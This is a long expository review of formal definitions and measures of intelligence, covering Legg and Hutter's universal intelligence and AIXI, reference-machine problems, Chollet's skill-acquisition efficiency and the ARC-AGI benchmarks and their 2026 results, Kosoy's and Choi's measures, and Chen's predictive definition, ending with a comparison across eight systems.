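AIXI ranks first because Legg and Hutter derived their scale, Υ, from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to match AIXI's equations. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls this ranking unsurprising, since AIXI maximises exactly the weighted average that defines Υ.

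AIXI is a learning procedure that begins with no experience, which complicates comparisons with people or trained AI systems. Genewein and colleagues, who use Legg and Hutter's scale informally to discuss superintelligence, say that a trained language model should be compared with an AIXI that has had the same training data. An adult also arrives at a test with decades of experience. Before scoring a person and a machine, an examiner has to decide how much each may know beforehand, and the formula doesn't specify this.

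### Bad reference machines

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a reversal like the one between agents A and B can be almost total. Suppose AIXI, using an ordinary reference machine, begins by moving left. An examiner can pick a different machine that assigns a weight of 0.999 to one world. In that world, an agent gets the maximum reward if it first moves right and no reward if it first moves left, whatever it does afterwards. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, while an agent that moves right once and then does nothing scores at least 0.999.

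A badly chosen machine can also make AIXI itself behave badly. Take any computable policy, such as doing nothing. Leike and Hutter construct a machine that gives nearly all the weight to a world that seems ordinary while the agent follows the policy but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. They call this weighting a dogmatic prior. AIXI with this machine does nothing for as long as it expects even a small reward from doing nothing, so it never learns whether departing from the policy would really end its rewards. Measured on the dogmatic machine, doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum intelligence. If the policy is harmful instead, the AIXI that follows it can score close to the minimum on the ordinary machine.

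A bad reference machine does much less harm to prediction than to action. A predictor of binary digits sees the right answer after every guess, so a bad machine causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. In a task that rewards each correctly predicted digit, a dogmatic reference machine can limit AIXI to one correct digit in three, which is worse than random guessing.

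These results leave little of AIXI's claim to be the best possible agent. AIXI still scores highest on its own machine, but a different AIXI would score highest on a different machine. Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that this is true of every agent, because for each agent some environment rewards exactly what it does and punishes anything else. Some agents are guaranteed, whatever the machine, to eventually perform about as well as possible on average, but AIXI is not one of them. An agent called BayesExp has this guarantee only because it keeps exploring, even through actions that it predicts are likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

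An obvious remedy is to allow only "natural" reference machines, but nobody has managed to define them. The mathematician Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no stable solution. Another option is to require that the chosen machine and a standard machine can simulate each other with short programs, but someone must still choose the standard machine. The limit on program length would also have to be strict. If the dogmatic AIXI gives up its dogma only when it expects a reward of less than 0.001 from following it, its machine can simulate the ordinary one with just 10 extra bits.

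No examiner would pick such a perverse reference machine by accident. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents, and they found that the ranking of their simple agents was fairly stable across natural choices. But this stability is not mathematically guaranteed for two agents with close scores, and a person and a machine with different strengths could easily have close scores.

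### An approximation that runs

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated it by sampling. As the reference machine, they used BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, and added an instruction for random events. They generated environments by choosing symbols at random until a program ended, ran each agent in them, and averaged its rewards. The average needs no explicit weights because each extra bit halves a program's chance of being generated. They ran each program twice, with its rewards reversed the second time, so that a random agent scored zero.

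Some programs never finish, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. Legg and Veness discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 steps to respond, which removed about one in ten. They also discarded programs that ignored the agent or never gave it any output.

Legg and Veness tested an agent that acted at random, one that tracked the average reward for each action, and three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. They also tested MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI that uses simplified models of the world and simulates possible futures. They ran every agent except MC-AIXI, which needed a lot of computation, in 10,000 sampled environments per test. After 100,000 rounds per environment, the agents ranked as the researchers had expected. From lowest score to highest, the order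 was the random agent, the average-tracker, the Q-learners from simplest to most refined, and MC-AIXI. MC-AIXI's score rose when it simulated more futures.

MC-AIXI lost its lead in shorter trials because its richer model of the world takes longer to learn. The other agents kept their order. The length of the trial can therefore determine which agent scores highest, much as it determines whether a child or an adult counts as more intelligent.

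The ranking survived small changes to the machine, such as using 2, 10 or 20 tape symbols instead of 5, or swapping the order of observation and reward. This is encouraging, but these are all variants of one machine. Legg and Veness describe their work as a single data point, and say only that the sensible behaviour of the first machine they tried gives them hope. They tested no people, but they looked through the environments themselves, and many of those with programs of about 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible to them.

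### When people take universal tests

José Hernández-Orallo developed tests on similar principles that people can take. His C-test, from the late 1990s, asks for the missing letter in a sequence and grades each question by the complexity of the pattern. For example, a, d, g, j continues with m and has a complexity of 9, while c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d continues with d and has a complexity of 14. Complexity here includes running time as well as program length, which makes it computable. Each question has one explanation that is much simpler than any other, so the answer depends less on the reference machine. Even so, the calculation is laborious. Legg and Veness note that finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program took more than two trillion program runs.

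Legg and Hutter report that people's results on the C-test were intuitively reasonable, but they object that the test only requires watching a pattern, whereas succeeding in the world requires acting in it. The C-test still has successors, and *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes one that uses language models as its reference.

In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an interactive test that an examiner could stop at any time, though the result would be more accurate the longer the test ran. It begins with very simple environments and gives the agent little time in each. The environments become more complex if the agent does well and simpler if it does badly. Random behaviour earns zero on average, and the agent can always affect its future rewards, so an early mistake doesn't ruin the rest of a trial. The test is meant to suit anything from a slow animal to a fast program,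 even if the examiner doesn't know in advance what kind of agent is being tested.

Javier Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and others then gave people and a basic Q-learning program a simplified test of this kind. The environments had three, six or nine randomly connected places to move between, and the good and bad rewards followed a fixed random path through them. Legg and Veness report that people did no better than the program.

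Hardly anyone would conclude that people are only as intelligent as a small table of numbers. Legg and Veness suspect that the result reflects the test's environments, whose simple random structure suits an algorithm better than a person. This is plausible, because the test drew its environments from a small family rather than from all possible programs. But it is risky to dismiss a test whenever people do badly on it, because a test that counts as valid only when people beat simple programs can't provide evidence that people are more intelligent. Nor has anyone shown that people would do better on a fuller sample. Legg and Veness could not make sense of many of the environments in their own fuller sample.

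### Reward, cost and unreal worlds

Using reward to convey a goal mixes the ability to work out the task with the ability to carry it out. Legg and Hutter accept that animal experiments have the same problem. The formula also assumes that the agent wants the reward. A brilliant mathematician who ignored the reward and thought about geometry would score about as well as someone pressing buttons at random. Legg and Hutter also point out that in people, rewards such as pleasure arise inside the body, but an agent that controlled its own reward could give itself the maximum. They suggest that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that observes the environment and issues rewards, but they treat this system as part of the environment for simplicity.

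Another objection is that Υ ignores how much computation an agent uses. It depends only on what the agent does, so an agent that thinks for a trillion years before each move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves in a second. Legg and Hutter defend this, as their remarks about the rat and the look-up table showed. They point out that agents do score higher for learning from few observations, and they treat efficient computing as an important but separate aim. Leike and Hutter's work makes the look-up table harder to dismiss as a mere thought experiment. They proved that a long enough finite table of AIXI's opening moves, which does no thinking at all, can get arbitrarily close to the maximum score, because later rewards count for less and less.

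Several later measures therefore take resource use into account. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, include an agent's resource use in its score, and treat environments that need heavy computation as more complex. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) studies the energy that intelligent systems need. It starts from Υ, calls it practically uncomputable, and replaces it with a weighted average over a finite list of tasks. The average is easy to calculate, but somebody has to choose the tasks and weights, which Υ was supposed to make unnecessary.

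The measure also averages over environments that nobody encounters. If the shortest program for chess had 2,000 bits, perfect chess would add at most 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ to an agent's score. Medicine or law would require far longer programs, so mastering them could add even less. Complex environments still affect the score collectively because there are so many of them. In Legg and Veness's sample, a significant share of the programs had 20 symbols or more. But most complex environments don't resemble anything that people do.

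Legg and Hutter would reply that generality is the point, and that a list of human tasks would favour humans. Their weights also avoid the no-free-lunch theorems, which assume that all problems count equally. But an examiner who wants to know whether a machine could run a hospital has little use for its average score over random programs. The AI researcher François Chollet likewise argues for measuring general intelligence against the range of tasks that people can face. Legg and Veness mention the compromise of using a complex reference machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in, so that lifelike environments have short programs. Genewein and colleagues also discuss changing the reference machine for this purpose. Choosing the reference machine then becomes a way of choosing which tasks matter, so the score again depends on the examiner's judgement.

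### Kosoy's measure

Yudkowsky's optimisation power needs a baseline distribution, and the weights 2^(−K) can provide one. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment theory, has pointed out that the resulting measure is nearly the same as her own measure of goal-directed intelligence.

Kosoy begins with a utility function and a set of beliefs about which environments are likely, which together give an agent's policy an expected utility. She then asks how long a program has to be to produce a policy that does at least as well. An agent has shown little intelligence if a 5-bit program can match it, and much more if matching it takes a program of at least 500 bits.

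Yudkowsky's formula can be compared with this measure by treating whole policies as the outcomes, ranking them by expected utility, and giving each one the baseline weight 2^(−K). If three policies do at least as well as the agent, one with a complexity of 20 bits and two with 22, their combined weight is 2⁻²⁰ + 2 × 2⁻²². Yudkowsky's formula takes minus the base-2 logarithm of that weight, which is 19.4 bits. Kosoy's measure gives 20 bits, the length of the shortest program. The two figures are usually close because the shortest program has the largest weight, unless a great many slightly longer programs also do at least as well as the agent.

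The match holds only if the utility function and the beliefs are fixed. When they vary, Kosoy subtracts their complexity. Suppose one all-purpose planning program has a 10-bit goal written into it, and a copy has a 50-bit goal instead. The copy is 40 bits longer and could score 40 bits more, although it plans no better. Subtracting the length of the goal removes this difference. Like Yudkowsky's requirement of short descriptions, it also prevents the mind that wanted exactly the coin tosses that occurred from getting a high score.

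Υ is an average reward and cannot exceed 1, whereas Kosoy's measure counts bits and has no such limit. Her measure also scores an agent on one goal at a time, so it can credit an agent that pursues its own goal and ignores an examiner's rewards. But it too depends on the reference machine, and someone has to work out the agent's goal.

The comparison with Yudkowsky also applies only to the version of her measure that ignores computing time. In that version, a short program that searches through enormous numbers of plans may do very well given unlimited time. No agent that does worse than this program can score more bits than the program's length, however efficiently it uses its time. A measure for real machines and people therefore has to limit running time as well.

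### Agents inside their own world

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not part of the game. The theory leaves out the fact that real agents run on hardware that their surroundings can damage or alter. AIXI can't consider the possibility that the world contains AIXI, because all its hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not. For the same reason, it has no correct hypothesis about a world that contains another AIXI.

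The most direct fix is to let the agent treat its own actions as part of the history that its hypotheses must explain. Wyeth and Hutter call this version joint AIXI and show that its predictions can fail even in a simple world where each reward copies the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident of the copying rule. Rescaling the predictions so that their probabilities add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic computable environment. The proof of failure assumes that an adversary chooses the actions, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself, so the failure may never occur in practice.

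Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) go further in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* by describing agents that form beliefs about whole universes that include themselves. These agents predict their own actions along with everything else. The theory uses a *reflective oracle* to include other agents of the same kind among the hypotheses. This is a mathematical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. It lets the agents predict one another without an endless regress.

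An embedded agent can depart from classical game theory when it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an identical agent. Suppose each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other gets nothing. Under classical game theory, each agent should defect, because defecting scores higher whatever the other does. An embedded agent reasons that its copy will choose as it does, so it compares 0.6 with 0.3 and cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues show that this kind of reasoning follows from Occam's razor, since a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

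This exposes Υ's assumption that the environment stays the same whichever agent is being tested. If the environment contains a fixed program that cooperates, an agent that defects earns 1 and scores higher than one that cooperates. But an agent built to defect would earn only 0.3 against its own copy. A score for agents that meet copies of themselves, as AI systems often do, has to take into account the agent's program as well as its actions.

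Genewein and colleagues credit this work with bringing AIXI and other universal agents into the theory. The theory still depends on a reference machine, because the agents of Meulemans and colleagues start from weights that favour short programs. The version of AIXI with a reflective oracle has one practical advantage, in that a program can approximate it ever more closely by running longer. But Wyeth and Hutter point out that this version assumes unlimited computing power, and that nobody yet knows how such an agent would treat the prospect of improving itself.

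## Is intelligence the ability to learn efficiently or to predict?

A look-up table of AIXI's opening moves can come close to the maximum universal intelligence even though it never learns anything. Definitions based on learning avoid this result because they depend on how a system acquired its ability as well as what it can do. Chollet proposed the best-known of these definitions in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He also designed a test to accompany it, and the test's latest version went from almost unsolved to a full score during 2026.

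### Why skill is weak evidence

When a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are good at learning. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have used general abilities that would have worked on other subjects too. We can't infer the same about a machine, because its developers can write chess knowledge into it or train it on more games than anyone could play in a lifetime. Chollet says that developers can "buy" as much skill as they like in this way. A machine's skill at chess is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a task that nobody had prepared it for.

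He concludes that a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to learn new skills across a broad range. On this view, the intelligence behind a chess program belongs to the researchers who made it.

Chollet gives the same answer to the writer Pamela McCorduck, who complained that whenever a computer managed something new, critics said it wasn't thinking. He replies that the complaint confuses a process with its product. That seems right, but the reply is fair only if the critics say in advance what would count as success. Chollet also accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when skill is all we want. A hospital that buys a program to read X-rays has little reason to care how efficiently the program learned.

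### The parts of the formula

In Chollet's model, a system trains on a task and then produces a program, which has to deal with new situations without further help. The formula has these parts:

- *Scope* is the set of tasks that count. The examiner gives each task a value, ω, and sets the level of skill, θ, that counts as solving it.
- *Priors*, P, are the fraction of the shortest solution that the system already contains at the start.
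- *Experience*, E, is the relevant new information that the system receives in training, again as a fraction of the shortest solution. If a slow learner needs to see something several times, it counts several times.
- *Generalisation difficulty*, GD, is the fraction of the shortest solution that one still has to add, given the system's starting state and the simplest program that would have been perfect in training.

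To illustrate generalisation difficulty, suppose a system has to label points on a line and is trained on two examples, −0.75 labelled "no" and 0.15 labelled "yes". The simplest rule that fits is "yes if above zero". This rule fails on the next point, −0.1, whose correct label is "yes". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. The task therefore has some generalisation difficulty, because the simplest rule that fits the training examples fails on a new point.

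The whole formula is

I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD/(P + E)]

where the sum covers every course of training, C, that brings the system up to the required skill, and p(C) is the probability of that course. A system that succeeds only half the time gets half the credit.

Take a task whose shortest solution has 1,000 bits, with ω and θ both set to 1, and three systems that always end up with that solution:

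| System | Bits at the start | Bits from training | GD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 200 | 800 | 0.5 | 0.5/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.50 |
| Slow learner | 200 | 1,600 | 0.5 | 0.5/(0.2 + 1.6) = 0.28 |
| Prepared system | 700 | 300 | 0.2 | 0.2/(0.7 + 0.3) = 0.20 |

All three have the same skill. The slow learner scores lower because it wasted half of its experience. The prepared system wasted nothing, and its priors and experience add up to the same 1,000 bits as the quick learner's. It scores lower because its developers had already done most of the generalising. If they had built in the entire solution, GD and the score would both be zero.

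Like universal intelligence, the formula relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it exactly and the result depends on a reference machine. The examiner also chooses the tasks and their values, which Chollet calls a subjective frame of reference. It is also hard to decide what counts as a prior. Chollet says that inborn learning strategies should not count against a system, because they are what he wants to measure. But P includes everything in the starting state that helps with the solution, and he concedes that the line between a learning strategy and knowledge is subjective.

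The definition also departs from ordinary usage. An elderly judge may learn new software slowly and still give the wisest rulings in the country. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. Chollet offers his definition as a useful one for research and says that others may be valid in other contexts.

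### Puzzles in place of the formula

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1), consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle gives about three examples of a grid before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, for instance by completing a symmetrical pattern or extending a diagonal line that bounces off obstacles. The original rules allowed three attempts.

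The design controls the parts of the formula without measuring them. Each puzzle comes with only a few examples, so solvers get little experience. Every puzzle is different, and Chollet kept 200 of them private, so that solvers would have to generalise. The puzzles require only knowledge of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry, which psychologists call core knowledge and which people seem to have from birth or soon after.

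But the score is the percentage of puzzles solved, which measures skill and isn't adjusted for priors or experience. The test therefore works as intended only if everyone who takes it starts with similar knowledge. Chollet wrote that systems with more extensive priors should not take it, which would clearly rule out a language model trained on a large part of the internet.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about 300 seconds on average, up from 30 in the previous version. More than 400 untrained people helped check that it was solvable. The best entry in that year's public contest, from a team at the chip company Nvidia, solved 24 percent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 percent in the 2026 contest and the winner reached 91.25 percent. Contest entries have to run offline on limited hardware, so these teams could not use the largest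 commercial models.

Some of the progress on these puzzles may have come from training on large numbers of similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes how a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked, repeating this millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this has happened with the leading models, intentionally or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving a puzzle given as numbers, called 3 green and 6 magenta. These match ARC's colour code, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the code. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material in training, but it doesn't show how much of the model's score came from that.

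### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with short games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to press keys or click cells, watch what changes, and work out what counts as winning. Later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration and keeps 110 harder ones private, half for testing commercial models and half for its contest.

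People solved every game, in the sense that at least two out of ten members of the public finished each one on first sight. If fewer did, the foundation sent the game back to its designers. So the 100 percent figure partly reflects how the foundation chose the games, and it doesn't mean that a typical person would finish all of them.

The score compares the number of actions that a machine and a person need. For each level,

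level score = (h/a)²

where *a* is the machine's number of actions and *h* is roughly the median among people who completed the level, all playing for the first time. A machine that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. Being faster than people earns a small bonus on a level, but no game can score above 100 percent.

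Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, and the weights add up to 15. A machine that finishes the first four levels in as many actions as a human but never finishes the fifth scores 10/15, or 67 percent. If it needs twice as many actions as a human on each of those four levels, it scores 17 percent.

This is closer to Chollet's formula than the puzzles were, since it measures a kind of experience. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous contest, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. The two can differ, because players also need actions to carry out a plan they have already worked out. Suppose a level takes at least 40 moves even for someone who knows the rules. A person who explores for 10 moves finishes in 50, and a machine that explores for 20 finishes in 60. The machine needed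 twice as much exploration but still scores 69 percent. If the level took at least 5 moves instead, the same amounts of exploration would give the machine 36 percent.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that only actions in the game count, however long a model reasons between them. A model can test a thousand plans in its reasoning before it makes one move, which a human tester with a time limit of 20 to 30 minutes can't do.

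### From under 1 percent to 100

The scores depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that passes each screen to the model and determines what it can remember. The foundation's standard harness treats all models alike and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The provider adapter is a harness that uses features of one developer's own system. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. The main results that the foundation has verified in 2026 are these:

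| Month | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models and Grok 4.20 scored lowest, at 0.1 percent. The July figure comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and the September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3* (TecStudio, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100 percent. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes ARC Prize's standard figure for the same model.

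OpenAI had argued for the adapter's two features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company had been puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple games. It found that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026) reports that with both features switched on, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent while it wrote a sixth as much text.

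Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, draws the opposite lesson from GPT-6 Astra's two scores. That title overstates the harness's role. The same two features took GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38 percent, and on easier games, so most of the gap to Astra's 99.9 percent must be due to the newer model. The adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, who also remember what they were thinking one move ago, while the standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies.

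A harness can also contain much or all of the solution. The foundation released one that scores 100 percent on the public games by replaying human moves. In a subtler case, researchers at Duke University built a harness around three public games, and the foundation tested it on the full public set. With the harness, Opus 4.6 rose from 0 to 97 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. The foundation therefore disregards public-set results such as the 99 percent that Zeng and colleagues report for their harness, which has models write each game's rules as a program.

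Smaller systems have made progress too. Faisal reports a winning score of 72.56 percent in the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56 percent on the contest's public leaderboard using an open model on a single graphics card. Its agents record confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files. Unlike the commercial models in the table, such entries are built specifically for these games.

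### What a full score establishes

In games whose rules it had to discover, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize observed it inventing a compact notation for each game's mechanics. By ARC Prize's criterion, a model that scores 100 percent has beaten the test. Astra's performance is hard to describe as retrieval of stored answers, and anyone who said in March that current methods could not learn unfamiliar games efficiently was wrong.

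On Chollet's definition, though, a full score shows only that the model reached the required skill with no more experience in the game than people need. P remains unknown, because nobody outside the company knows how many similar games the model was trained on. If the quick learner and the prepared system in the earlier example needed the same number of moves, they would get the same score on ARC-AGI-3, although by the formula one is two and a half times as intelligent as the other.

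The tests are also narrow in scope. They cover small, silent, turn-based games with a definite way to win, while the foundation defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive but no proof of general intelligence, and expects the model to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. Scores on these games cannot confirm or refute that prediction.

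### Outputs per bit of program

Chollet gives a finished program no credit, however capable it is. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, measures exactly that, the finished system, and still manages to exclude the look-up table. Choi's *intelligence density* is

I = log₂ N / C

*C* is the length in bits of everything needed to specify the system, and *N* is the number of independent outputs it can produce in response to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help to describe the other more briefly. Multiplication shows how this works. Choi allows 7 bits per entry in a table and 800 bits for the method taught at school, including the small table it relies on:

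| System | C (bits) | N | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of one-digit products | 700 | 100 | 0.0095 |
| Table of two-digit products | 70,000 | 10,000 | 0.00019 |
| School method, two-digit numbers | 800 | 10⁴ | 0.017 |
| School method, 100-digit numbers | 800 | 10²⁰⁰ | 0.83 |

(Choi prints 0.00005 for the larger table, apparently from a base-10 logarithm.) As the numbers get longer, the table's density falls towards zero, while the method's density grows without limit because the same 800 bits handle numbers of any length. Choi calls the first case *memorising* and the second *knowing*, and treats this difference in growth as the real criterion. An electronic circuit that adds numbers needs more gates for longer numbers, so its density stays about constant, and Choi says that it computes without knowing.

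Choi's case against purely behavioural definitions rests on Blockhead, a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that passes Turing's test by looking up a stored reply to every possible conversation. For conversations of 100 words with a vocabulary of 10,000, Blockhead would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, and its density would be around 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. Density requires no rewards or environments, unlike Legg and Hutter's measure. Choi regards the two measures as complementary, since Legg and Hutter's concerns the ability to cope with new environments and density concerns what a fixed system can already do.

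The definition does not include correctness, so a program that multiplies and then adds 1 to every answer has nearly the same density as one that multiplies correctly. Choi accepts this and calls such a system a powerful but poorly calibrated generaliser. Choi also admits that a source of truly random numbers technically meets the criterion, and adds correctness as a separate condition to deal with this.

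A program that prints back whatever anyone types is simpler and causes more trouble for Choi's measure. It is extremely short, and typical inputs are independent of one another, so its outputs are too. Its density is therefore higher than that of the multiplication method and grows without limit. Choi could answer that density is relative to a domain and that this program knows only copying. This reply preserves the distinction between memorising and knowing but rules out comparisons between domains. Choi's own figures also show the difficulty with such comparisons. The human brain, at some 10¹⁴ bits, has a far lower density in arithmetic than a very small program, which Choi attributes to the brain's breadth. Language models and brains both count as knowing, but the measure provides no agreed way to decide which is more intelligent.

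### Prediction, and benefiting from it

Another approach measures intelligence by how well a system predicts what will happen. Joseph Chen of the University of Tokyo defends a version of this approach in *On the universal definition of intelligence*. He borrows his method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a definition meant to replace a vague everyday concept is neither true nor false, only more or less satisfactory. Such a definition should resemble the old concept and be exact, fruitful for science and simple. When zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, for example, they made the concept of a fish less like the everyday one but more fruitful.

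Chen applies these criteria to six existing definitions: IQ, complex problem solving, reward, adaptation to an environment, learning efficiency and prediction. He argues that existing definitions are generally too centred on people and hard to use in comparisons. Exactness matters especially here, because a phrase like "learn well" can mean different things for a person and a machine. He rates prediction highest because it explains a lot and can be tested.

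One advantage of defining intelligence as the ability to predict is that an examiner can ask a person and a machine for the probability of the same future event and score both on the same scale. A standard scoring rule gives each forecaster a penalty of −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability they gave to what actually happened. If it rains, someone who said 80 percent gets a penalty of 0.32 bits and someone who said 50 percent gets 1 bit. The examiner still has to choose the events, and weather, football and share prices would produce different rankings.

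Chen's *extended predictive hypothesis* defines intelligence as the ability to predict accurately combined with the ability to benefit from the predictions, which he calls gainability. He sees the gap between prediction and behaviour as the main weakness of the older definition, which is based on prediction alone. Under that definition, a weather model that made perfect forecasts would be highly intelligent even if it never acted on them, not even to save itself from a flood.

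The weather model's result depends on how we combine the scores for the two abilities. Suppose it scores 0.9 for prediction and 0 for benefit, while a farmer who covers her crops when she expects frost scores 0.7 and 0.5. If we multiply the two scores, the model gets 0 and the farmer gets 0.35. If we average them, the farmer wins by 0.6 to 0.45. But if prediction counts three times as much as benefit, the model wins by 0.675 to 0.65. A definition meant to settle comparisons between people and machines needs a justified rule for combining the scores.

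Measuring benefit also brings back the problem of wealth and power, since a rich investor gains more than a poor one from the same correct forecast, and a prisoner may gain nothing. Counting gains as a percentage of wealth would give the two investors equal scores but would not solve the problem for the prisoner.

Chollet's objection to measuring skill also applies to prediction. A printed tide table predicts a year of high tides, and a captain who follows it benefits, but astronomers and mathematicians did the thinking. Chen's two conditions don't discount what a forecaster's makers supplied. The tide table fails the benefit condition only if the captain's gain doesn't count as the table's own. The same question arises for today's language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text, because most of the benefit goes to the people who use them.

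## Do the definitions rank the same systems alike?

A printed tide table can predict well, and an ordinary refrigerator can score more bits than a writer. Each definition of intelligence has odd results of this kind. To find out how far the definitions really disagree, we can apply them to the same eight systems:

- a thermostat
- a look-up table that stores a good response to every situation it can meet within some time limit
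- an exhaustive search with unlimited time
- a chess engine such as Deep Blue
- natural selection
- a large language model acting as an agent, which uses tools and carries out tasks in many steps
- one person
- a large organisation, such as an aircraft manufacturer

Kurzweil's order can't rank these systems, even with functional information as its unit. It applies to one purpose at a time, and a thermostat and a chess engine share no purpose. The table covers five other definitions. Nobody has measured most of these systems, so the ratings are estimates based on the formulas. A dash means the definition yields no rating, either because it doesn't apply or because nobody has the necessary figures.

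| System | Optimisation power | Efficient cross-domain optimisation | Universal intelligence | Skill-acquisition efficiency | Prediction | Choice that decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Low | Low | Low | Zero | – | How many readings to count |
| Look-up table | High | Low | High | Zero | High | Whether storage is a cost |
| Exhaustive search | Highest | Low | Highest | Low | High | Whether time is a cost |
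| Chess engine | High at chess | Low | Low | Low | High at chess | How much chess matters |
| Natural selection | High | Low | – | Low | – | Whether wasted organisms are a cost |
| Language model agent | High | High or low | – | – | High | Whether to count training |
| One person | Medium | High | – | High | Medium | Which tasks to include |
| Large organisation | High | Medium | – | – | High | Where the system ends |

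The two efficiency columns agree fairly well where both give a result, although Yudkowsky counts time and materials while Chollet counts built-in knowledge and experience. The other columns differ widely.

### Results, costs and breadth

Optimisation power depends only on results, so it tends to rise with resources. An aircraft manufacturer achieves things that none of its engineers could achieve alone. Yudkowsky says that the wealthier of two equally intelligent opponents usually wins.

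Even a thermostat can reach a large total. If it keeps a room in the right one of 32 equally likely one-degree bands, it scores 5 bits. If every hour counts as a separate, independent problem, its total over 100 winter days is 12,000 bits, although its average is still 5 bits per problem.

Dividing by resources reverses many of the ratings, especially for exhaustive search. AIXI, the most intelligent agent possible on Legg and Hutter's definition, searches exhaustively over hypotheses and plans, so it is close to the least intelligent on Yudkowsky's. The AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum excluded exhaustive search by requiring speed. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* quotes their definition of intelligence as the power to "rapidly find an adequate solution" in what looks like an immense search space.

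Chollet's formula doesn't include computing time, but a search that returns the simplest rule consistent with its training examples still gets a low score. The search solves only the tasks for which that rule is enough, and their generalisation difficulty is about zero, so its score on them is too.

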